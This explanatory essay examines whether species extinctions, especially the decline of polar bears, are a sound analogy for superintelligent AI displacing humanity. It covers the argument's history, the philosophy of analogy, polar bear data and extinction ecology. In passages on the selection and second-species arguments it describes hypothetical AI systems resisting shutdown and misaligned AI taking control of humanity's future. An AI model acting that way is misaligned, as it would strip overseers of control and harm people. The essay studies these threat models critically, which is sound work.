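# Are species extinctions a sound guide to the risk that AI displaces humanity?

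## What does the comparison claim, and how can it be tested?

Humans have pushed many animals out of their habitats and driven some to extinction. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that AI systems more capable than humans could do the same to humanity. This is an argument from analogy, which reasons from a known case (the source) to an unknown one (the target) based on what they have in common. Here the source is the record of humans and other animals, and the target is a future in which humans share the planet with machines that outperform them.

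Polar bears, which hunt from sea ice, are the plainest example. Humans burn coal, oil and gas for heat, transport and electricity, which warms the climate and melts the ice. Hardly anyone wishes the bears harm. They lose their hunting grounds because people have the power to change the Arctic and use it for other purposes, and the bears cannot understand the process, let alone stop it. In the same way, the argument goes, a machine far more capable than humans could wreck the conditions humans live in while working on something else. The polar bear example has no traceable author. Named writers who make the comparison have mostly used other animals, such as gorillas, chimpanzees, rhinos and orangutans.

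A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is better than humans at almost every cognitive task. Even *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay that disputes the danger, adopts this definition for the sake of argument. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend, which it can do without being hostile.

The possible outcomes also need separate names, because the same warning can cover very different ones. Extinction means no humans are left. Displacement means something has pushed humans out of roles, resources or territory. Disempowerment means humans are alive but no longer control their own future. Gorillas, for example, still exist, but they have lost much of their forest and have no say over the rest.

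### Four arguments under one comparison

The polar-bear story is an instance of the side-effect version, which has these steps:

1. A party that can reshape an environment may, while pursuing unrelated ends, destroy what another party needs to live.
2. Humans have done this to polar bears and other animals.
3. A superintelligence could have that kind of power over the environment humans depend on, and could pursue ends to which human survival is irrelevant.
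4. So a superintelligence could destroy the conditions of human life without aiming to.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, made this argument in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He wrote that humans would most likely die out as "a banal side effect" that they could predict no better than rhinos predicted their own extinction. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a campaign page by PauseAI, makes the same argument more simply, saying that people do not hate animals but have uses for the places where animals live.

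Tegmark's own example fits the argument imperfectly. He attributes the loss of the West African black rhino to human plans for its habitat and its horns, but killing an animal for its horn is not accidental harm. His example of an orangutan in a rainforest that loggers are clearing fits better. The argument also depends mostly on its third step, which requires both power and indifference, and facts about bears or orangutans don't show that a machine would have either.

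The superior-intelligence version needs no account of how the harm comes about:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities.
2. A superintelligence would exceed humans in those abilities.
3. So the fate of humans would come to depend on the superintelligence.

The best-known instance is a sentence in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares humans in that position with gorillas, whose fate "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves". This is a modest conclusion, because dependence is compatible with a good life for humans, if the machine is well disposed, and with a terrible one. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page from the research group AI Impacts ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), draws the harsher conclusion that humans lose control over the future and the future loses most of its value. To get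 from dependence to that loss, the argument needs a further premise about what the machine would do with its position, which the comparison with gorillas does not provide.

In the competition version the two parties are after the same things:

1. When two species live off the same limiting resource, the one that uses it more effectively can drive out the other. Biologists call this competitive exclusion.
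2. Humans have outcompeted many species in this way.
3. AI systems would need resources that humans also need, and would be better at securing them.
4. So AI systems would leave humans without the resources to survive.

*Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 New Scientist comment piece by the AI researcher David Krueger, presents this as one basic argument for taking extinction seriously. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar claim about superior competitors long before. Krueger then added, "less abstractly", that AI could displace humans economically, and politically through its powers of manipulation. This is a somewhat different claim, because people who lose their jobs and political influence are badly off but still alive. An argument for displacement therefore needs more before it becomes an argument for extinction. The competition argument also differs from the polar-bear story in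 its mechanism, since people melt the sea ice that bears hunt from without wanting it for themselves.

The selection version takes a process from biology where the others take an animal:

1. Where copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others, the traits that make for more copies spread.
2. AI systems come in many variants, and people copy some and abandon others.
3. Selfish traits, such as resistance to being switched off, would help an AI system to persist and spread.
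4. So AI systems would come to put their own persistence ahead of human interests.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set out an argument of this kind in 2023. PauseAI presents a version on its campaign page, where it concedes that AI models do not copy themselves, that they do not mutate as organisms do, and that people rather than the environment decide which ones survive. It then argues that a single self-preserving system would be enough to take over. That last step does not depend on natural selection, which is about how traits become common in a population. A lone rogue system would be dangerous, if at all, because of what it can do rather than how many copies it has left.

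Each of the four arguments could be wrong without undermining the others. The side-effect argument could hold even if humans and AI competed for very little, and the gorilla comparison does not depend on whether developers keep firm control over which systems they copy.

### From Butler's machines to Tegmark's rhinos

The idea that machines might succeed humans is almost as old as the theory of evolution by natural selection. Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* after emigrating to New Zealand as a young man. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of mechanisation and evolution, recounts that he then wrote to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, under the pseudonym Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared on 13 June 1863 and treated the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as the "primordial types of mechanical life" from which more complicated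 machines descended. Butler thought machines were gaining ground daily and would eventually enslave people, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. He reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler based his forecast of human disempowerment on applying Darwin's theory directly to machines, not on a comparison with animals such as bears or gorillas.

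The animal version of the comparison took its familiar form in Bostrom's book. Bostrom wrote that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their position to cleverer brains. Right after the sentence about gorillas, he points out a difference between the two cases that people who repeat the comparison tend to leave out. Humans can act first, because they will design the first superintelligence if anyone does, whereas gorillas played no part in designing humans.

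Two variants followed, both of which AI Impacts quotes. In 2015 Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. Sam Altman, now head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and concluded that humans would do best to merge with the machines. Bostrom's variant is about intelligence and Altman's is about competition, though both sound like the same warning about species.

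Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Russell framed this as an open question, and his proposed answer is to build machines that pursue only human objectives and stay uncertain what those are. Edoardo Campanella, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, stressed in the Taipei Times in 2024 that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to their superiors by chance, whereas humans would be doing so by design.

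The most careful statement of the argument came a year after Russell's, in Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks humans can.) Ngo called the argument the "second species argument", because humanity might end up as the second most powerful species on Earth. He broke it into four claims: (1) people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals; (3) their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes undesirable by human standards and trade off against human goals; and (4) such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. In the conclusion, Ngo ranked the claims by his confidence in each, given the ones before it. He was most confident that the AIs would be built, then that misaligned agents would gain control,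 then that their goals would be misaligned, and least confident that they would pursue large-scale goals.

The history of humans and gorillas bears on the claim about control, but not on whether an AI would have large-scale goals or whether those goals would conflict with human ones. Ngo trusted those last two claims least, and he defended them with arguments about how developers train AI systems.

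By 2023 the comparison had reached general magazines, with Tegmark in TIME and Krueger in New Scientist. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, said in 2024 that he liked it as a two-sentence summary, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", but called the logic far from airtight. In October 2025, after Nobel laureates and celebrities had signed a call to ban superintelligence until experts agree that it can be made safely, Tegmark used the comparison again in a radio interview, The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He asked whether humans or tigers are in the cages at the zoo, said that lions cannot grasp how a rifle works, and cited the black rhino again (the printed text has "North American", apparently a mistake for the West African rhino in his earlier essay). He urged listeners to think of superintelligence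 as "a new robot species" rather than a technology like the internet. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book warning about superintelligence in which, as a review in The Spectator put it, humans would be "irrelevant to its designs". This is the side-effect version of the argument without the animals, which suggests that the argument doesn't need them.

### How philosophers test an analogy

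Any two things resemble each other in some way, so a list of resemblances proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes and that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the known similarities between the source (here, species extinctions) and the target (AI displacing humanity), and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is everything true of the source that may or may not be true of the target, and the argument's conclusion always comes from this group.

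In the polar bear comparison, the positive analogy includes the dependence of both humans and bears on physical conditions that a stronger party could alter. The negative analogy includes the fact that humans build AI, whereas bears did not build humans. Whether a future AI would have the power to alter those conditions and no reason to refrain belongs to the neutral analogy, because calling it a similarity would assume much of what the argument is meant to show.

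Hesse also required a causal link in the source between the features the two cases share and the feature carried over to the target. She added that the known differences must not include any essential property of the source. But what counts as essential depends on the argument, so Paul Bartha, a philosopher who published his own account in 2010, starts from the connection itself. His first condition, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome. His second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In a causal argument like the polar-bear one, the shared features must therefore be the ones that produced the outcome.

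One analogy that worked comes from pharmacology. In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects too. A drug's effects depend heavily on its chemical structure, so the similarity was relevant. But it still took trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people to show that meperidine relieves pain.

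The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example of a bad analogy. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but we shouldn't infer that congruent line segments do too, because the logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

A similarity can count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life. Another parallel between humans and gorillas therefore does not necessarily strengthen the case that AI could displace humanity.

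### Barnett's objection and the reply from possibility

Some people in the AI risk debate would rather drop such comparisons. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complained that people mistake analogies for arguments, and that analogies give the false impression that a specific, credible model of AI lies behind them. His main objection is that people choose analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which might turn on its keeper once grown. Barnett asked why she had not picked a golden retriever. If nothing about actual AI systems favors the frightening animal over the reassuring one, readers are being persuaded by the choice of animal.

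Species extinction is one of many analogies for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, written for policymakers, collects 55 and warns against using them without reflection. Even within biology there are rival cases. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum essay, argues that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict, or indifference. But this claim is about cases where both sides are powerful, and the worry about AI is that humans would be too weak to make it settle for mutual avoidance, as polar bears are with humans.

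Barnett did accept analogies as a way to explain an unfamiliar idea, or as members of a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a base rate. For the second use, he wanted people to search for all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the comparison. Readers who disagreed answered that no superintelligence exists to be studied, so everyone is extrapolating from something, and that an open comparison at least makes its assumptions visible. One of them pointed out that Barnett's own sketch of the future, with AIs "born directly into our society", implicitly invoked the image of children. He replied that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. That is true, but the passage also shows how hard it is to stop using analogies.

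The stronger reply is that an analogy can show that something is possible without showing that it is probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or that it deserves investigation. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets might be inhabited, since they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. Susan Stebbing, a twentieth-century logician, found this suggestive because Reid claimed so little; John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. The same distinction applies to the debate about AI. The threat humans pose to polar bears shows that a powerful party can destroy a weaker one without hating it, but it does not show how often powerful parties destroy weaker ones.

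Barnett concedes the point about possibility, so the two sides are closer than the title of his post suggests. They still disagree about how seriously to take a possibility. Ngo borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the century. People could doubt the message and still think it worth serious preparation. But Ngo warns against applying this reasoning when the chance of catastrophe is far below one per cent. So he too requires more than a bare possibility, and the probability has to be estimated from something other than the analogy.

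Some writers also compare the training of an AI to the evolution of humans. This comparison is easy to confuse with the others, but it is about how goals arise, not about what a stronger party does to a weaker one.

For the four versions, Bartha's conditions come down to three questions.

1. **What caused the outcome in the source case?** The usual answer for gorillas is human intelligence, and it is open to challenge. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths and do not obviously dominate them, and that humans may owe their position to culture, the knowledge they store and pass on, more than to individual brains. Ngo adds a drive to survive and thrive.

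2. **Is that cause present for AI?** The answer depends on the first one. If culture did the work, then what matters is how well AI systems accumulate and share knowledge, and a high score on a test of reasoning is weak evidence. If the drive to survive did it, the question is about an AI's motives.

3. **Does anything new in the AI case block the outcome or strengthen it?** The first move that Bostrom mentions could block it, since humans choose what to build and can inspect it beforehand. The speed of electronic hardware and the ease of running one program in many places at once could strengthen it.

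## What is happening to polar bears, and which features of their case does the argument use?

Polar bears live mostly on seals, and they need sea ice to catch them. The *Status Report on the World's Polar Bear Subpopulations* (2024) is the fullest recent account of how the species is coping as that ice disappears. It comes from the Polar Bear Specialist Group, the panel of polar bear scientists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species. As of May 2026, the group had announced no newer status table.

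### From burning fuel to fewer cubs

Nobody has to touch a bear to harm it. The harm comes about in these steps:

1. Greenhouse gases from burning fuel trap heat, and the Arctic warms.
2. The sea ice breaks up earlier in spring and freezes later in autumn.
3. The bears have less time to hunt seals, especially in spring, when they put on the fat that carries them through the summer.
4. They go longer without food, often ashore, where there is little to eat.
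5. Females get thinner and raise fewer cubs, because a mother has to feed her young from her own reserves.
6. When too few cubs grow up to replace the adults that die, the population shrinks.

Biologists have followed this chain closely in Western Hudson Bay, at the southern edge of the bears' range in Canada. The ice there has always melted completely in summer, so the bears have always fasted, but the fast has grown longer. Between 1979 and 2022, the ice retreated 4.2 days earlier and returned 2.8 days later each decade, lengthening the ice-free season by about a month in total. Females without cubs have become lighter over the past 40 years. Researchers have also linked the survival of cubs, young bears and bears over 20 to when the ice breaks up.

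Off Alaska, Siberia and the Norwegian islands of Svalbard, bears used to hunt on the ice all summer. Now the ice retreats beyond the shallow coastal waters where most of the seals stay. A bear can follow the ice out over the deep ocean or go ashore, but it goes hungry in both places.

### How many bears there are

The IUCN Polar Bear Specialist Group estimates that there are 26,000 polar bears in the world, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22,000 to 31,000. The estimate comes from a 2016 paper. In 2005 and 2009 the group estimated 20,000 to 25,000, but the higher figure doesn't show that the population has grown, because both the number of bears and the group's information about them changed.

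The group divides the species into 20 subpopulations. Its table lists three as declining, five as stable and two as growing over roughly the last bear generation, with too little data to judge the other ten. It labels most of these trends "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent. Over two generations or more, the group can judge only four subpopulations. Western Hudson Bay and the Southern Beaufort Sea have declined, Southern Hudson Bay is stable, and the Barents Sea has grown.

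Western Hudson Bay has the clearest decline, though its counts come from two methods that don't compare well.

| Year | Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Capture and recapture | 1,194 | 1,020–1,368 |
| 2004 | Capture and recapture | 935 | 794–1,076 |
| 2011 | Capture and recapture, core area only | 806 | 653–984 |
| 2011 | Aerial survey | 1,030 | 754–1,406 |
| 2016 | Aerial survey | 842 | 562–1,121 |
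| 2021 | Aerial survey | 618 | 425–899 |

Polar Bears International, a conservation organisation, compares the top and bottom rows, which implies that the area has lost half its bears, but it warns that the methods differ. The aerial surveys are a better guide to the trend. Their estimates also fall, although the drop from 2011 to 2016 was not statistically significant.

Some of the bears missing from Western Hudson Bay may have moved to Southern Hudson Bay. The 2021 survey found 224 fewer bears in Western Hudson Bay than in 2016, while a comparable count in Southern Hudson Bay found 223 more. In papers for the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board (NWMB, 2024), officials combined the counts for the two areas, which came to 1,892 bears in 2011, 1,622 in 2016 and 1,621 in 2021, and concluded that the population was stable. That is a fair reading of 2016 to 2021, but the combined count fell by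 14 per cent over the decade. Migration explains the losses poorly, because the marked bears that crossed the boundary were mostly adult males, while the decline was among adult females and young bears.

Hunting may also have contributed to the decline. The share of Western Hudson Bay bears that hunters took each year rose from 2.5 per cent to about 6.5 per cent by 2021, partly because communities worried about safety and partly because Inuit reported more bears. Canada's Polar Bear Technical Committee (2025) lists the subpopulation as "likely declined" on the scientific evidence and "increased" according to Indigenous knowledge. These assessments may conflict less than they seem to. Hunting pressure fell in the 1950s and 1960s, so older residents may be comparing today with a time when bears were scarce. Bears also spend more time on land as the ice season shortens, and many researchers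 attribute the rise in dangerous encounters to this, according to Canadian Geographic.

### What could happen by 2100

In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Péter Molnár and colleagues estimated when survival would fall in different polar bear subpopulations. They modelled how much energy a bear has stored at the start of a fast and how quickly it uses that energy, and from this estimated how many days bears can fast before cub survival, and then adult survival, drops sharply. They compared those limits with the number of ice-free days that a climate model projected for each region.

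The team made the comparison for two emissions scenarios. If emissions stay high, falling reproduction and survival would put all but a few high-Arctic subpopulations in jeopardy by 2100. Moderate emissions cuts would delay the declines but probably would not save every subpopulation. Polar Bears International says more starkly that all but a few populations could be lost by 2100 without climate action. "In jeopardy" is more careful than "lost" because a population can stop replacing itself long before its last member dies.

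The IUCN Polar Bear Specialist Group adds that nobody can predict the year in which a given subpopulation will cross its limit, because data on how fat the bears are is missing for many regions and future emissions are unknown. The group does not think this uncertainty casts doubt on the basic link between the bears' survival and sea ice over productive water.

### Where less ice has not meant fewer bears

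The Chukchi Sea and the Southern Beaufort Sea lie side by side north of Alaska, and each has lost summer ice at about 31 per cent a decade. Researchers concluded that bear numbers in the Beaufort fell by more than a quarter, and perhaps by nearly half, in the first decade of this century, then apparently levelled off. In the Chukchi, bears captured between 2008 and 2011 were in at least as good condition as those from around 1990. Food probably explains the difference. The Chukchi may be the most productive Arctic sea, and the Beaufort is among the least productive, so Chukchi bears can start a long fast with more fat.

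Svalbard lies in the Barents Sea, where the ice-free season has lengthened by about 32 days a decade since 1979, faster than in any other subpopulation's range. Yet researchers have found no consistent trend in the body condition of Svalbard's mostly coastal bears, and surveys in 2004 and 2015 found similar numbers of them, about 200 to 300 in 2015. The wider Barents Sea population grew for at least a decade after Norway stopped hunting in 1973. It may still have been recovering from the hunt while its habitat shrank, which would hide some of the harm from losing ice. One warning sign is that few females den on important denning islands when the ice around them forms late.

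Warming has helped some bears in the high Arctic for now. Thick ice that lasts for years is poor seal habitat, and thinner ice that melts and refreezes each year lets more life grow beneath it. Bears in the Gulf of Boothia were fatter in 2015–2017 than in 1998–2000. The number of bears in M'Clintock Channel rose from 284 to 716 between 2000 and 2016, though reduced hunting probably contributed. The group calls such benefits transient because warming is reducing the annual ice too.

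The *20th Working Meeting of the IUCN/SSC Polar Bear Specialist Group* (2024) recognised the bears of south-east Greenland as a separate subpopulation. They live in fjords where the sea ice lasts less than 100 days a year, too short a season to support them. They survive by hunting from freshwater ice that glaciers shed into the fjords. This shows that polar bears can live with very little sea ice if they have a substitute. But glacier ice is available only where glaciers reach the sea, and nobody yet knows how many bears live this way.

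Polar bears are therefore threatened, not extinct. The IUCN classes them as vulnerable, and its specialists' table lists none of the 20 subpopulations as lost. The AI argument can use them only as an example of serious harm without malice, because their extinction is still a projection. Tegmark's black rhino is extinct, but people killed it partly for its horn. The argument needs an extinction that has already happened and that nobody wanted, and neither animal provides one.

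### What the AI argument takes from the bears

The side-effect version of the argument relies on four features of the case: the harm is indirect, nobody intends it, many actors cause it together, and it continues after people know about it.

The evidence that the harm is mostly indirect is strong. Polar Bears International's *New Research Shows Greater Stress on Western Hudson Bay Polar Bears* describes modelling led by the US Geological Survey in which loss of sea ice and access to prey threatened the species more than anything else, including hunting and industry. People also kill bears directly, but they have controlled this much better, since wildlife agencies can set quotas or close a hunt but can't do the same for melting ice. In M'Clintock Channel, the bear population recovered within two decades of a hunting ban.

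The harm is also unintended, but it comes more from poor coordination than from the kind of indifference the AI argument describes. Many people care about polar bears, and governments pay for aerial surveys to count them. The ice still melts because billions of people and firms each add a little to the warming, and none of them could save it by stopping alone.

In the usual story, one superintelligence pursues one set of goals. It would have no coordination problem, so if it destroyed the conditions for human life, it would be because it did not care enough to avoid doing so. The polar bear case provides little evidence about how likely that is. The case is more like a future in which many companies and AI systems each do something that looks harmless. In that future, each system's good intentions might not be enough to protect people. This warning is less familiar than the one people usually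 draw from the bears, and arguably better supported.

The harm has continued after people learned of it. Manitoba listed the polar bear as threatened in 2008 and was still drafting its recovery strategy in August 2026, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Polar Bear (Ursus maritimus)* (2026). Canada listed the species federally in 2011 and published a proposed management plan in July 2025. Ontario's goal is to "extend the length of time that the species persists in Ontario" as far as possible, which suggests that the province expects to lose its bears eventually. So a powerful party will not necessarily stop once it sees the damage. But the damage continues largely because so many actors cause it, so this feature is not independent evidence about a single machine.

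Polar bear cubs starve when a fast outlasts their mother's fat, because the species depends on one condition, the ice, that humans have the power to change. None of the four features causes these deaths. A cub would starve just the same if somebody had melted the ice out of spite. By Bartha's causal test, then, the comparison depends on whether humans are vulnerable in a similar way.

### Are humans as vulnerable as polar bears?

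Polar bears have four obvious weaknesses, and humans share only one of them outright.

| | Polar bears | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | Sea ice, mostly over shallow, productive water | Nearly every kind of land, from Arctic coasts to deserts |
| Diet | Mostly seals | A huge range of plants and animals |
| Reproduction | Generation of 11.5 years, usually one or two cubs at a time | Generation of 25 to 30 years, usually one child at a time |
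| Numbers | About 26,000 | More than 8 billion |

Habitat is the biggest difference between polar bears and humans. Bears can adapt somewhat. Some in Alaska now feed on the remains of bowhead whales that local hunters leave on shore, but there are only enough remains near a few villages, which can't sustain the species. Polar Bears International reports that individual bears have changed their behaviour but the species shows no sign of evolving to cope with warming. Humans in the Arctic have far more options, since a community that can no longer hunt from the ice can buy food that arrives by ship or plane.

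Humans reproduce more slowly than polar bears, so they would take longer to recover from losing the same share of their population. Polar bears also recover slowly. When the Southern Hudson Bay count rose by 29 per cent in five years, the IUCN Polar Bear Specialist Group thought it highly implausible that births alone could explain the increase. But there are roughly 300,000 people for every polar bear, so humans could suffer enormous losses and still have a large population to recover from.

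Large numbers protect a species best against local misfortunes. The Norwegian Bay subpopulation had about 200 bears when researchers last counted it, in the 1990s, so a few bad years could wipe it out. Numbers help less against a change that happens everywhere. All 19 subpopulations with sea-ice records have lost summer ice, at rates from 2 to 31 per cent a decade. Being numerous and widespread would likewise protect humanity much less from a harm that reached everyone at once.

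Most people, as individuals, lack the flexibility that humans have as a species. More than half of humanity lives in towns and cities that grow little of their own food. They rely on electricity, fuel, fertiliser, clean water and transport, and a failure in one of these can spread to the rest. For example, a city without power soon has trouble pumping water and keeping food cold. A city-dweller is therefore more like a polar bear than the table suggests, because both depend on conditions they did not create and cannot restore by themselves.

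The collapse of the systems that feed cities could kill billions of people, but unlike bears without sea ice, farmers, herders and fishers in many places could go on feeding themselves, if badly. People could also repair what had failed, unless something kept stopping them. To put humans in the position the bears could be in by 2100, a side effect would have to remove something that people need everywhere and cannot replace, such as breathable air, bearable temperatures or enough sunlight to grow crops. Polar bears face that kind of loss because the sea ice they depend on melts with a few degrees of warming. Humans have no single need that is so easy to remove by accident, so an AI would have to change the planet far more drastically to wipe them out as a side effect than to wreck the systems that feed their cities.

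## How do species drive others extinct, and does intelligence decide it?

Human-caused climate change accounts for few of the extinctions of the past 500 years, and two of the four arguments depend on what caused the rest. The competition version assumes that stronger competitors regularly drive weaker ones extinct. The superior-intelligence version assumes that intelligence gave humans their power over other animals.

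### How species die out

A species dies out when deaths outnumber births for long enough. That can come about in four main ways:

1. Its habitat changes, so that it can no longer find the food, shelter or climate it needs. Farmers clear a forest, for example, or engineers dam a river.
2. People hunt, fish or harvest it faster than it reproduces.
3. A predator or a disease arrives from elsewhere, usually because people brought it, and the native species has no defence.
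4. A competitor takes the food, light or space it lives on.

These routes can combine. Sodhi (2009), in a textbook chapter on ecology, points out that clearing a habitat can also let in an invader or a disease, or give hunters easier access, which makes it hard to name a single cause. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* describes an example from the Hawaiian Islands, where pigs damage the forest, the damage helps introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes infect native birds with malaria and pox.

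Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) counted the causes the Red List gives for the loss of 782 animal and 153 plant species since 1500. Some of these species are only possibly extinct, and some survive in captivity. Introduced species played a part in 33 per cent of the animal losses and about 25 per cent of the plant losses. Hunting and harvesting played a part in 19 per cent of the animal losses and 24 per cent of the plant losses, and farming in 20 per cent of the plant losses. These figures overlap because a species can have several causes. For almost half of the 935 species, the assessors had listed no cause. Among the rest, introduced species played a part in 63 per cent of losses.

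Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, used a stricter standard. They reviewed later records of 981 extinctions and attributed 9 per cent to introduced species alone, counting only cases where the evidence made this certain or highly likely. Introduced species contributed alongside other causes in another 13 per cent, and may have contributed in 13 per cent more.

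The causes also differ between islands and continents. In a 2025 paper, Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona analysed 912 extinctions. Introduced species were the most frequent cause on islands, and habitat loss was the most important on continents (Stolte, 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Nearly two thirds of the lost species lived only on islands (Mongabay, 2025, *A slowdown, not salvation*). Saban and Wiens estimate that habitat loss and introduced species together account for more than two thirds of the losses (Anthony, 2025, *Extinctions and Optimism*). They found no evidence that climate change had increased extinctions in the past 200 years. Wiens expects that to change, but few species have so far gone extinct in the way the polar bear might.

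None of these counts lists competition as a separate cause. The Red List groups a rat that eats eggs, a fungus that kills frogs and a weed that shades out other plants under one heading. To judge the competition version, we have to separate these causes.

### When one competitor excludes another

Georgy Gause, a Moscow biologist, published the classic experiments on competition between species in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He grew two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled pond animals, in tubes and regularly fed them bacteria. Each species multiplied until its numbers levelled off when it was grown alone. When the two shared a tube, both grew at first, but then *Paramecium caudatum* died out and *Paramecium aurelia* survived. But when Gause paired *caudatum* with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, both survived. *Bursaria* fed mostly on yeast at the bottom of the tube, and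 *caudatum* on bacteria higher up.

Gause was testing equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had worked out separately in the 1920s. For two competing species they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

N is the number of individuals, and the left-hand side is how fast that number changes. The growth rate r is how quickly the species multiplies when resources are plentiful. K is the carrying capacity, the number the environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient α₂₁ is the harm one individual of species 1 does to species 2, compared with the harm one more member of species 2 would do. A value of 0.5 means that two individuals of species 1 use up as much of what species 2 needs as one member of species 2.

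Suppose K₁ is 1,000, K₂ is 600, and both coefficients are 0.5. The populations stop changing when the brackets equal zero, so N₁ = 1,000 − 0.5N₂ and N₂ = 600 − 0.5N₁. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.75N₁ = 700, so species 1 settles at about 933 and species 2 at about 133.

Now let species 1 do more harm to species 2, and leave everything else alone.

| Effect of species 1 on species 2 (α₂₁) | Species 1 settles at | Species 2 settles at |
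|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 778 | 444 |
| 0.5 | 933 | 133 |
| 0.59 | 993 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 0 |

At 0.8, a full population of species 1 uses as much of the environment as 800 members of species 2 would, but the environment can support only 600. Species 2 then declines however few are left, and species 1 excludes it. The tipping point in this example is 0.6.

At 0.5, species 2 has lost more than three quarters of the population it would have had alone, and in the equations it stays at that level forever. A stronger competitor can therefore shrink a weaker one drastically without ending it. The weaker species survives if enough of what it lives on is something the stronger one doesn't use, like the yeast in Gause's tube. (A real population of 133 could still die out in a couple of bad years, which the equations ignore.)

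If both coefficients stay at 0.5 but K₁ rises above 1,200, species 1 still excludes species 2, because half of K₁ is then more than K₂, which is 600. A competitor whose needs overlap only partly with those of another species can therefore still drive it extinct if the competitor is numerous enough. So the conclusion of the competition version depends not only on whether AI systems would be better at securing resources, but also on how much their needs overlap with human needs and how far they would expand.

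These equations have no separate parameter for intelligence. Like sharper teeth or deeper roots, it could matter only by changing a carrying capacity or a competition coefficient.

### Why predators and diseases do more damage than competitors

The ecologist Mark Davis argued in *BioScience* in 2003 that competition from introduced species rarely causes extinction, whereas introduced predators and pathogens often do, especially on islands and in lakes. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached a similar conclusion in *Species invasions and extinction* (2008). They found that oceanic islands had roughly one naturalised foreign plant species for every native one, yet few native plants had died out as a result, while introduced predators had wiped out many native animals. Céline Bellard, Phillip Cassey and Tim Blackburn reported in 2016 that introduced species were the most common threat associated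 with vertebrate extinctions since 1500, though they did not count competitors and predators separately.

Later work mostly supports that distinction. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, found no conclusive case of foreign plants alone driving a native plant extinct. Foreign species now make up nearly a fifth of North America's vascular plants (the group that includes trees, grasses and ferns), but Peh and Bird report little or no evidence that this has driven native species extinct.

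Introduced predators have a much worse record. The brown tree snake eliminated more than half of the native bird and lizard species from Guam, and two of the three native bat species. People released the rosy wolfsnail, a carnivorous snail, on several Pacific islands to control the giant African land snail, another introduced species, but it also ate the native snails. Peh and Bird attribute to it the loss of 51 species in the Partulidae family in less than ten years, and Blackburn and colleagues give a total of at least 134 snail species.

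The wolfsnail is a better example of the side-effect version than polar bears or black rhinos, because the extinctions it caused have already happened and nobody wanted them. The people who released it had the power to change the islands' wildlife and were using that power for something else. They also planned the release, so some foresight was not enough to save the snails.

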